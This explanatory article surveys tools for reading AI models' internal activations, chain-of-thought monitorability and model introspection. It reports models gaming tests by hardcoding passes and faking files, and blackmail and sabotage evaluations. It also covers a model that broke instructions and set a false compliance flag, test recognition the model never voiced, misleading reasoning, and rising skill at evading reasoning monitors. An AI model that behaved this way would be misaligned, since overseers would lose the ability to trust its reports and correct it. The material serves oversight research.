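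Training requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some are about an instruction in the target's prompt, such as to talk like a pirate. Some are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations in the original text. This third kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Training also takes little compute, about 10 hours on one high-end AI chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

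The oracles could also answer questions unlike those in their training. Other researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to play a version of the game Taboo, in which each copy hints at a secret word like "moon" without saying it. An oracle read activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In a task where a larger model followed hidden, encoded instructions, the difference was smaller (59% against 52%). On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's inputs and outputs beat the oracle.

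An oracle doesn't show how it arrived at an answer, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses when it has little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes wrong answers that repeat a word from the question, such as "secret", or from the target's prompt, such as "password". The probability that an oracle assigns to its answer helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 90% of the time with Gemma-3-27B, but only 67% of the time with Gemma-2-9B, where chance would give 50%.

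### Is the oracle reading the model or the text?

Suppose an oracle receives a target model's activations from the words "United States" and correctly identifies the currency as the dollar. The activations may have contained "dollar", or the oracle may have recovered only "United States" from them and supplied the currency from its own training. Researchers call the second case text inversion. It reveals nothing about the target except the text it was processing, which the researchers already knew.

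In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary language models six sets of questions like the one about currency, which earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalisers. The models saw the text but no activations. Llama-3.1-8B got 64% right on average, the same as a verbaliser built from it using the method that Activation Oracles extend. With Ministral-8B, another small model, the text-only model got 68% and the verbaliser 61%. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser has found anything beyond the text.

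A better test uses facts that the target has been trained on and the verbaliser hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the names, so that a person with a Spanish-sounding name might come from Spain, the verbaliser got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy on country fell to 3%. When the attributes were made up as well, it scored zero on all six.

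They also did the reverse, training the verbaliser but not the target on the invented facts. A faithful verbaliser should score zero on this test, because the target contains no information about these people. The verbaliser they tested gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. This is the most damaging result, since anyone using the tool would have concluded that the target contained information it had never learned.

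Karvonen and colleagues responded by building their own version of the shuffled test. The target's prompt was just "My name is" followed by a name. For the open models, the oracles identified the person's attributes about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for copies without the special training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figure was 35%, though the choice of training data made no clear difference there. The oracles had never learned these facts and the text didn't contain them, so any improvement over guessing had to come from the target's activations. But the open models themselves answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time, so the oracles missed most of what was there to find. (The researchers suspect that this knowledge was brittle, because the models did little better than chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form.)

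Other researchers have struggled to use the oracles. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they gave a model a logic puzzle that lacked a key piece of information, and the oracle couldn't identify what the model was confused about. It did better at explaining why a model had changed its line of reasoning, but a follow-up experiment suggested that it was mostly repeating nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. It did detect when researchers had tampered with a model's activations, before the effects showed in the text. The researchers think the weaknesses can probably be fixed.

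*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. It recommends better training conversations and input from several layers at once, but expects the largest gains to come from a better training task, which nobody has found yet. Extra training on the concept a developer wants to detect can make an oracle worse at naming it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that could no longer name the concept they had trained on and were usually confident when they failed, although a simple probe could still find the concept in their activations.

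*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) deliberately uses text inversion. One model writes out whatever text it can recover from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. People can compare the recovered text with the original input, which makes the method more trustworthy. But the text shows what the activation retains of the input, not how the target model has interpreted it.

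### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian may answer "yes" because the question makes that a plausible guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented a tool that needs neither questions nor known answers.

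The method uses three copies of a model. The first, the target, stays unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, receives one of the target's activations and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original activation. A sparse autoencoder also encodes an activation and then reconstructs it, but it uses a list of features instead of text.

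At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never had an activation as input. So the researchers ask another Claude model to summarise what a language model might "think" about snippets of text. Before the main training begins, they train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the snippets' activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

Suppose the next activation comes from the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but pretend that this one has two, 0.6 and 0.8. One round of training could go like this (the descriptions and numbers are invented):

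1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions. One is "a comic rhyme, probably ending in *rabbit*", and another is "a recipe for carrot soup".
2. The reconstructor turns the rhyme description into (0.8, 0.6) and the soup description into (1, 0).
3. A program adds up the squared errors. The rhyme description gets (0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.08, and the soup description gets (0.6 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 0.80.
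4. The program adjusts the verbaliser so that descriptions like the rhyme become more likely and descriptions like the soup less likely.
5. It also adjusts the reconstructor so that both descriptions would produce something closer to (0.6, 0.8).

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the tool's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the tool does no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone got the tool to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

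For Claude Opus 4.6, the real description at the end of the carrot line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans this rhyme ahead, as an older Claude model did. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, but the description had evidently captured something that the model was using.

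### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

The real description also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which are not in the prompt. Training does not directly penalize such inventions, because the score compares two lists of numbers and no one checks the text in between.

This can go wrong because the reconstructor also learns from false descriptions, such as the soup description in the last step of the example. If the verbaliser kept writing "carrot soup" for rhymes about rabbits, the reconstructor would gradually learn that "carrot soup" means a rhyme about a rabbit, and its error would shrink even though the description was still false.

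In the extreme case, the two models could develop a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the initial summaries, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The finished tools seem not to have this problem. The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. These changes would have disrupted a code that depended on the exact wording, but the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

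But a description can help the reconstructor through its ordinary meaning and still be false. For one text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular set of royal annals. That claim still conveys that the text is about Korean history, which is most of what the reconstructor needs. On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction improved.

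Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Their data support both practices, but only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is "thinking" could be more or less reliable than claims about the text, and the researchers have no direct way to find out.

The descriptions are most convincing when they lead to something people can verify. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, and in one case before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. They used the descriptions only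 to decide where to look, so a few wrong details did no harm.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 recognised without saying so

Developers test a new model by putting it in situations where it could misbehave. These tests are less reliable if the model recognises them as tests, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Developers can spot it easily when the model writes "this looks like a test", but it may also recognise a test without saying so.

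In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to replace it and was having an affair. In the transcript Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers then looked at 16 evaluations, seven about safety and nine about capabilities. In each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if an AI grader judged that at least one of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of being tested. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never said it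 was being tested. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test.

According to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. They also showed it in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

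The comparison with real conversations matters because a transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, which makes false alarms likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident (1 − 0.999^50). A rate below 1% on ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But researchers can't assume that false alarms are always rare. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same kind of tool to models that each have their own target word. Mentions of another model's word were mostly rare, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it didn't belong.

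Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made the tests more realistic to see whether the model's measured awareness of being tested fell. For example, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they rewrote, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. These results suggest that the measure is not just noise.

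The percentages still don't estimate how often the model recognises a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the measured rate was lower than the rate of awareness that the model stated openly. The tool sampled only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, and even tokens right next to an open statement had descriptions that didn't mention it. So the tool can miss awareness that the model states openly, and it presumably misses some unstated awareness too.

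### Finding a hidden motive

Researchers can check descriptions of a model's internal activity against the truth if they planted a motive in the model themselves, but they can't do this for Opus 4.6, because nobody knows what it really recognised.

Anthropic had such a model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the models that score answers during training. The listed biases included higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

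The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of this experiment. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use interpretability tools or search the training data. To win, the auditor had to do more than notice the chocolate; its report had to show that the model had knowledge of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

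According to Anthropic, an auditor without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a Natural Language Autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected the habits.

A 12% success rate can still be useful, because an auditor can try more than once. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72% to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report, compared with at most 26% at the lower rate. Someone would still have to tell the correct report from the wrong ones.

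Some features of the experiment favoured the new tool. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. The descriptions from a version trained at a later layer included particular biases but not the general idea, and in a real audit nobody would know in advance which layer to use. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained the fictitious study. When a description named the study, the information might have come from those weights instead of the activation, which is the problem that Li and colleagues identified. This hardly matters for an auditor, since the information came from the misaligned model either way, but it matters a good deal for anyone who wants to know what the model was computing at that moment.

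The tool also didn't help when the auditor could search just the early training data, which contained the fake documents. The auditor often found the study almost immediately by searching for "reward model" or a similar term.

The computation these autoencoders require limits how widely developers can use them. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Training the tool for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Developers therefore can't use it to monitor everything a model does during training, though a linear probe may need little enough computation for that.

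### The Jacobian lens

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced the Jacobian lens, a kind of tool that takes less compute. It doesn't use a second language model, so no second model's knowledge can get mixed into the translation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the details.

The researchers ask what would happen to the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones, if they nudged an activation in a middle layer very slightly. The answer is a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. They average these grids over many positions in a thousand prompts and get one grid, **J**, for each layer. Averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. What survives is the general tendency of an activation to make the model say certain words, now or later.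 To read an activation **h**, the researchers calculate:

lens(**h**) = softmax(**U** · norm(**J** **h**))

**J** converts the activation into the form the last layer uses, and "norm" rescales it. **U** is the model's own table for turning its final activation into a score for every token, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

When a model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that require an unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

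The rates for Opus 4.6 don't show whether evaluation awareness changes what a model does, so the researchers also used the lens to study Sonnet 4.5 in a similar blackmail test. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and words like "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments like "fake" and "fictional" from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

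So evaluation awareness was only part of the reason the model behaved well. The model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong. The exact number of blackmail attempts shouldn't carry much weight, because words like "experiment" and "testing" also have uses unrelated to suspicion, and removing them may have disturbed other things.

A list of single words leaves the reader to work out what each one refers to. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to mean that the situation isn't real. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, "fake" appeared again, but apparently referred to the model's own plan. The lens also shows only words that are a single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into pieces. If the lens shows only "photo", the reader can't tell which word it belongs to. An extension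 called the Oracle Lens, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses for comparison, describes activations in whole phrases, but it relies on a trained language model, which could again add knowledge of its own.

In October, Anthropic released an improved version, the J++ lens. The original gives every position in the thousand prompts equal weight, though some add little but noise. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also calculates the Jacobians more robustly and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the unstated steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

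Better averaging can't help with computations that bypass these words. When researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It evidently represented the language in some other way, which the swap didn't change. The researchers warn that a model could carry out well-practised misbehaviour in the same way, with nothing suspicious showing in the lens.

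## Does a model's written reasoning still show how it reached its answer?

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, often still shows how it reached its answer, especially on long tasks, but less reliably than a year ago. Reading it requires no special tools or access to activations, and another language model can do the reading. This makes it the easiest way to find out what a model is doing, and developers have come to depend on it. But OpenAI found in September 2026 that its newest model's chain of thought contains less of what an overseer needs, and the company's chief scientist expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

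### Why models write their reasoning down

A model produces each token in one pass through its layers, from bottom to top. Frontier models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each layer builds on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can do before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, the model writes an intermediate result as text, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass.

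Suppose that to answer a question, a model must follow a chain of 250 pages, each of which names the next. For simplicity, assume the model has 100 layers and each layer can follow one link. The first pass reaches the 100th page, and the model writes down its name. The second pass reaches the 200th page, which the model also writes down, and the third pass finishes the chain. Later passes can use some activations from earlier ones, but a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer again only as a written token. Someone reading the two notes therefore learns which pages were 100th and 200th, but not which pages the model visited in between.

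Developers introduced written reasoning to make models more capable, and its benefit for safety was a coincidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called this benefit a "new and fragile opportunity".

Written reasoning is fragile evidence of how a model reached its answer, partly because the argument for relying on it covers only tasks too long for the model to complete in one pass. On shorter tasks, the model can write anything, or nothing, and still get the answer right. Even on long tasks, the notes only have to be useful to the model, so they may be incomplete or unclear to a person.

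### What overseers have caught by reading

In March 2025, OpenAI described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports that the model, when asked to write a complex function, worked out that the tests checked only whether the program finished and inserted "return true" instead. In another task, it replaced 19 project files with empty imitations until the tests passed. Its reasoning contained blunt remarks such as "Let's hack", which a monitor built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could detect.

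Overseers still find things by reading models' written reasoning. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of its new model, OpenAI examined how models reasoned about very hard hacking problems. In 43% of a sample of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, speculated about whether other AI agents were around and whether it could contact them. Astra did so in under 4% of cases.

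The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges with some targets out of bounds. In a subset of runs especially likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the task allowed, but still often attacked targets on the simulated internet. An overseer who saw only the attacks might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood the rules.

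### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI researchers built a set of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers already know the answer. In some tests they make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the result. Other tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor answers a question about a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated.

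Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100 (the numbers are invented). The monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The researchers combine the two into a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags none also scores 0. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25. If the model starts writing less and the monitor catches only 50 of the cheating runs, with the same number of false alarms, the score falls to 0.45.

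A monitor with a score of 0.72 could still raise mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. If a model cheats in one run out of 1,000, it cheats in 100 of 100,000 runs. The monitor would flag 80 of those and 9,990 honest runs, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Serious misbehaviour may be even rarer. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 of them (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73.

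Monitorability is also an easier standard to meet than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can leave out most of how the model reached its answer and still show that the model cheated.

A monitor may see only the model's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or both. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read reasoning do better than those that see only actions, and longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Actions are enough to catch a model doing something like deleting a database. They are much less useful for catching a model that does badly on a test on purpose, because its answers look the same as those of a less capable model.

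### GPT-6 Astra writes less

With access to only the reasoning, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the overall drop to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence the monitor needs. Astra sometimes writes little or no reasoning. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when researchers compared long chains of thought of the same length.

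The mismatch between the written reasoning and what influenced the answer persisted on two tests. One used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of it. This is worse than giving no justification, because it would mislead a reader about why the model answered as it did. The test is good evidence because the researchers added the opinion themselves and could measure its effect.

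When the monitor saw only actions and final answers, it scored higher on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this difference was a real improvement, since Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often on the same health test, but some came from flaws in the tests. When the monitor had access to everything, it still generally scored lower on Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade them, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the shorter reasoning and the misleading justifications appeared without any such instruction.

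Astra's reasoning is also a little harder to read. The UK institute could generally understand it, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an earlier example, in which OpenAI's o3 generation used words like "marinade" and "watchers" far too often and in several senses.

### Doing more without words

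The simplest explanation for shorter reasoning is that better models need less of it. Researchers test this by giving a model maths problems and making it answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. They estimate how long each problem would take a person, then find the solving time at which the model gets half the problems right. Redwood Research used Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the human times in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, so its results are rough.

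The UK institute's result rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, a more than eightfold increase. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra also did many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could.

OpenAI looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), a study co-written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One cause is lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers its perplexity to 4. The first stage of training consists of lowering perplexity.

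Every developer wants to lower a model's perplexity, meaning to make it better at predicting text, but this also lets the model write out less of its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the two changes are strongly correlated. Developers tend to improve several things at once, so the correlation can't establish how much of the change in written reasoning comes from perplexity itself. But if perplexity is the main cause, developers can't keep reasoning readable just by avoiding a few bad training methods.

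### How training changes what a model writes

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. After OpenAI caught a model cheating in 2025, researchers penalised it for "bad thoughts". The model learned to stop writing down its intentions but kept cheating. So developers who use the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour have a strong reason not to train on what they find there.

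A related worry is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome". A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were bad at it, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

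But six months later, when the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed only 16.1% at that length, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking just 1.7%. On the UK institute's version of the test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. All of these models do worse when the reasoning is longer.

Nobody has a good explanation yet. In the March study, reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, made models much less able to control their reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor. But Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish what Astra wrote in its reasoning to any significant degree. OpenAI's November study found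 that reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can each raise controllability. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between these cases.

A model's high degree of control over its written reasoning doesn't prove that it hides anything. According to Inc. Russia's report on the November study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

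### The dispute over Astra's design

Developers could also change a model's design so that it needs to write down less of its reasoning. Astral Codex Ten describes a model that sends the result from its top layer back to the bottom as a list of numbers, without turning it into a token. Such a model could follow all 250 links in the earlier example without writing anything down. The numbers would still be available to inspect, but reading them would require the imperfect tools that translate activations.

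How much this matters depends on how long the model can compute before it writes a token. A model that runs its 100 layers four times per token can do 400 steps between tokens instead of 100, but it still has to write down some of its reasoning on longer tasks. A model that can loop for as long as it likes may never have to write any down.

Just before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique to improve the model's performance, and that this may have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes the report, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company denied that Astra's thinking takes place in a hidden layer. It said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional.

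Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* states as fact that OpenAI changed its models' architecture in a way that lets them compute for longer before each token of reasoning, but draganover says only that Astra is "reportedly" a looped model.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain why Astra controls its reasoning better. This claim doesn't cover how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes increase that ability. It is possible that a new design let Astra write less and that OpenAI didn't want this.

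Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the first two authors on the 2025 fragility paper. Understanding AI reports that the three had raised concerns about keeping models legible. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. The three dispute its account.

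### Anthropic's models

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic found "stronger covert capabilities" in it than in its predecessors, but not strong enough to overturn the company's argument that the model is safe to release. If perplexity has the same effect on Claude as on OpenAI's models, Mythos 5.2 should also be able to solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

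An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown warning signs. Anthropic gave it transcripts in which an AI had begun to undermine a research project, and let it carry on. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its actions were much more likely than those of the older models to differ from what it had written in its reasoning.

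In another test, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros or Python scripts. It used Python anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true in its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone checking the work, but The Decoder reports that an activation verbaliser described the variable as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". Such descriptions can be false, but the variable was in the code, so in this case an overseer would have learned more from the model's actions than from its reasoning.

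### How much is left to read

On tasks that require long reasoning, the original argument still seems to hold. OpenAI took maths problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and asked it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with access to everything caught it every time. The monitor had an advantage because it was set up to look for irrelevant maths. OpenAI still concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

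Models can still misbehave without written reasoning when the task is simple enough, and the range of such tasks grows as models do more in a single pass. Half an hour of competition maths is a lot for one pass, but much less than a long research project requires.

Pachocki told reporters in September that monitoring models' thoughts would continue to get harder, and his team's November study reached the same conclusion. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, reading reasoning will very probably no longer meet OpenAI's needs, and says there is no promising backup. A forecast that precise is hard to justify from two or three model releases, but there is little doubt that monitoring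 is getting harder.

### Keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, calls this "a gentle way" of saying that losing monitorability would be highly dangerous. Developers need to measure monitorability to follow the recommendation. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for calculating g-mean², so other developers can run many of the same tests. draganover wants every frontier lab to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

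Measurement helps only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI says it will accept further decline beyond some limit only if it has new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It is looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability, and for training methods that encourage readable reasoning without teaching models to hide things. It is also studying alternatives, including monitors that read activations and training models to confess. It says it is unsure whether any of this will be enough.

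Developers could also use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that such a model can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes less, and is easier to monitor. But this approach takes more computation, which makes it slower and more expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. Developers who use it would be at a disadvantage against those who don't, so it probably needs an agreement among developers or a rule.

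Outside testers often don't see the reasoning at all. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and had to compare Astra with an older model. The UK institute planned to monitor summaries of Astra's reasoning during its hacking tests, but on long runs up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

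## Can a model detect what is happening inside itself?

Some models can detect that researchers have altered their activations, even when nothing in the text reveals the change. They miss most of these changes, and when they report one, they often get its content wrong. As models write down less of their reasoning, developers would like to ask them what they are doing. Their answers are useful only if they depend on the model's internal state and aren't just plausible guesses.

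### How a model can be right without looking

A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is correct, but it learned the phrase in training rather than by inspecting its architecture. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can write a convincing account of its own thoughts whether or not it has access to them.

A model can also guess what is happening inside it from text it has just written. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) studied this using sampling temperature, a setting for how much chance affects the choice of each token. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the more likely token's probability rises to 94% at 0.5 and falls to 67% at 2. High temperatures therefore produce odder text.

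Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a modest kind of introspection. Song and colleagues then repeated the test with four models from OpenAI and Google, but sometimes asked for a "factual" sentence and sometimes for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. The researchers also had each model judge the temperature used for the other models' sentences. The models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's, and no better than chance at either.

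Song and colleagues compare this to a person who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever. The conclusion is true and about their own body, but anyone else in the room could have reached it by reading the same thermometer.

### What counts as introspection

Introspection is a model's reporting of its internal states by means of those states, and not by guessing from its text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first published in October 2025, breaks this down into four conditions:

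1. Accuracy: the report is true.
2. Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. Internality: the state affects the report inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

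The need for metacognitive representation is the hardest to see. Suppose researchers push a model's activations towards the word "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" because the push has made that the most likely next word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model never needed to recognise anything about itself to produce it.

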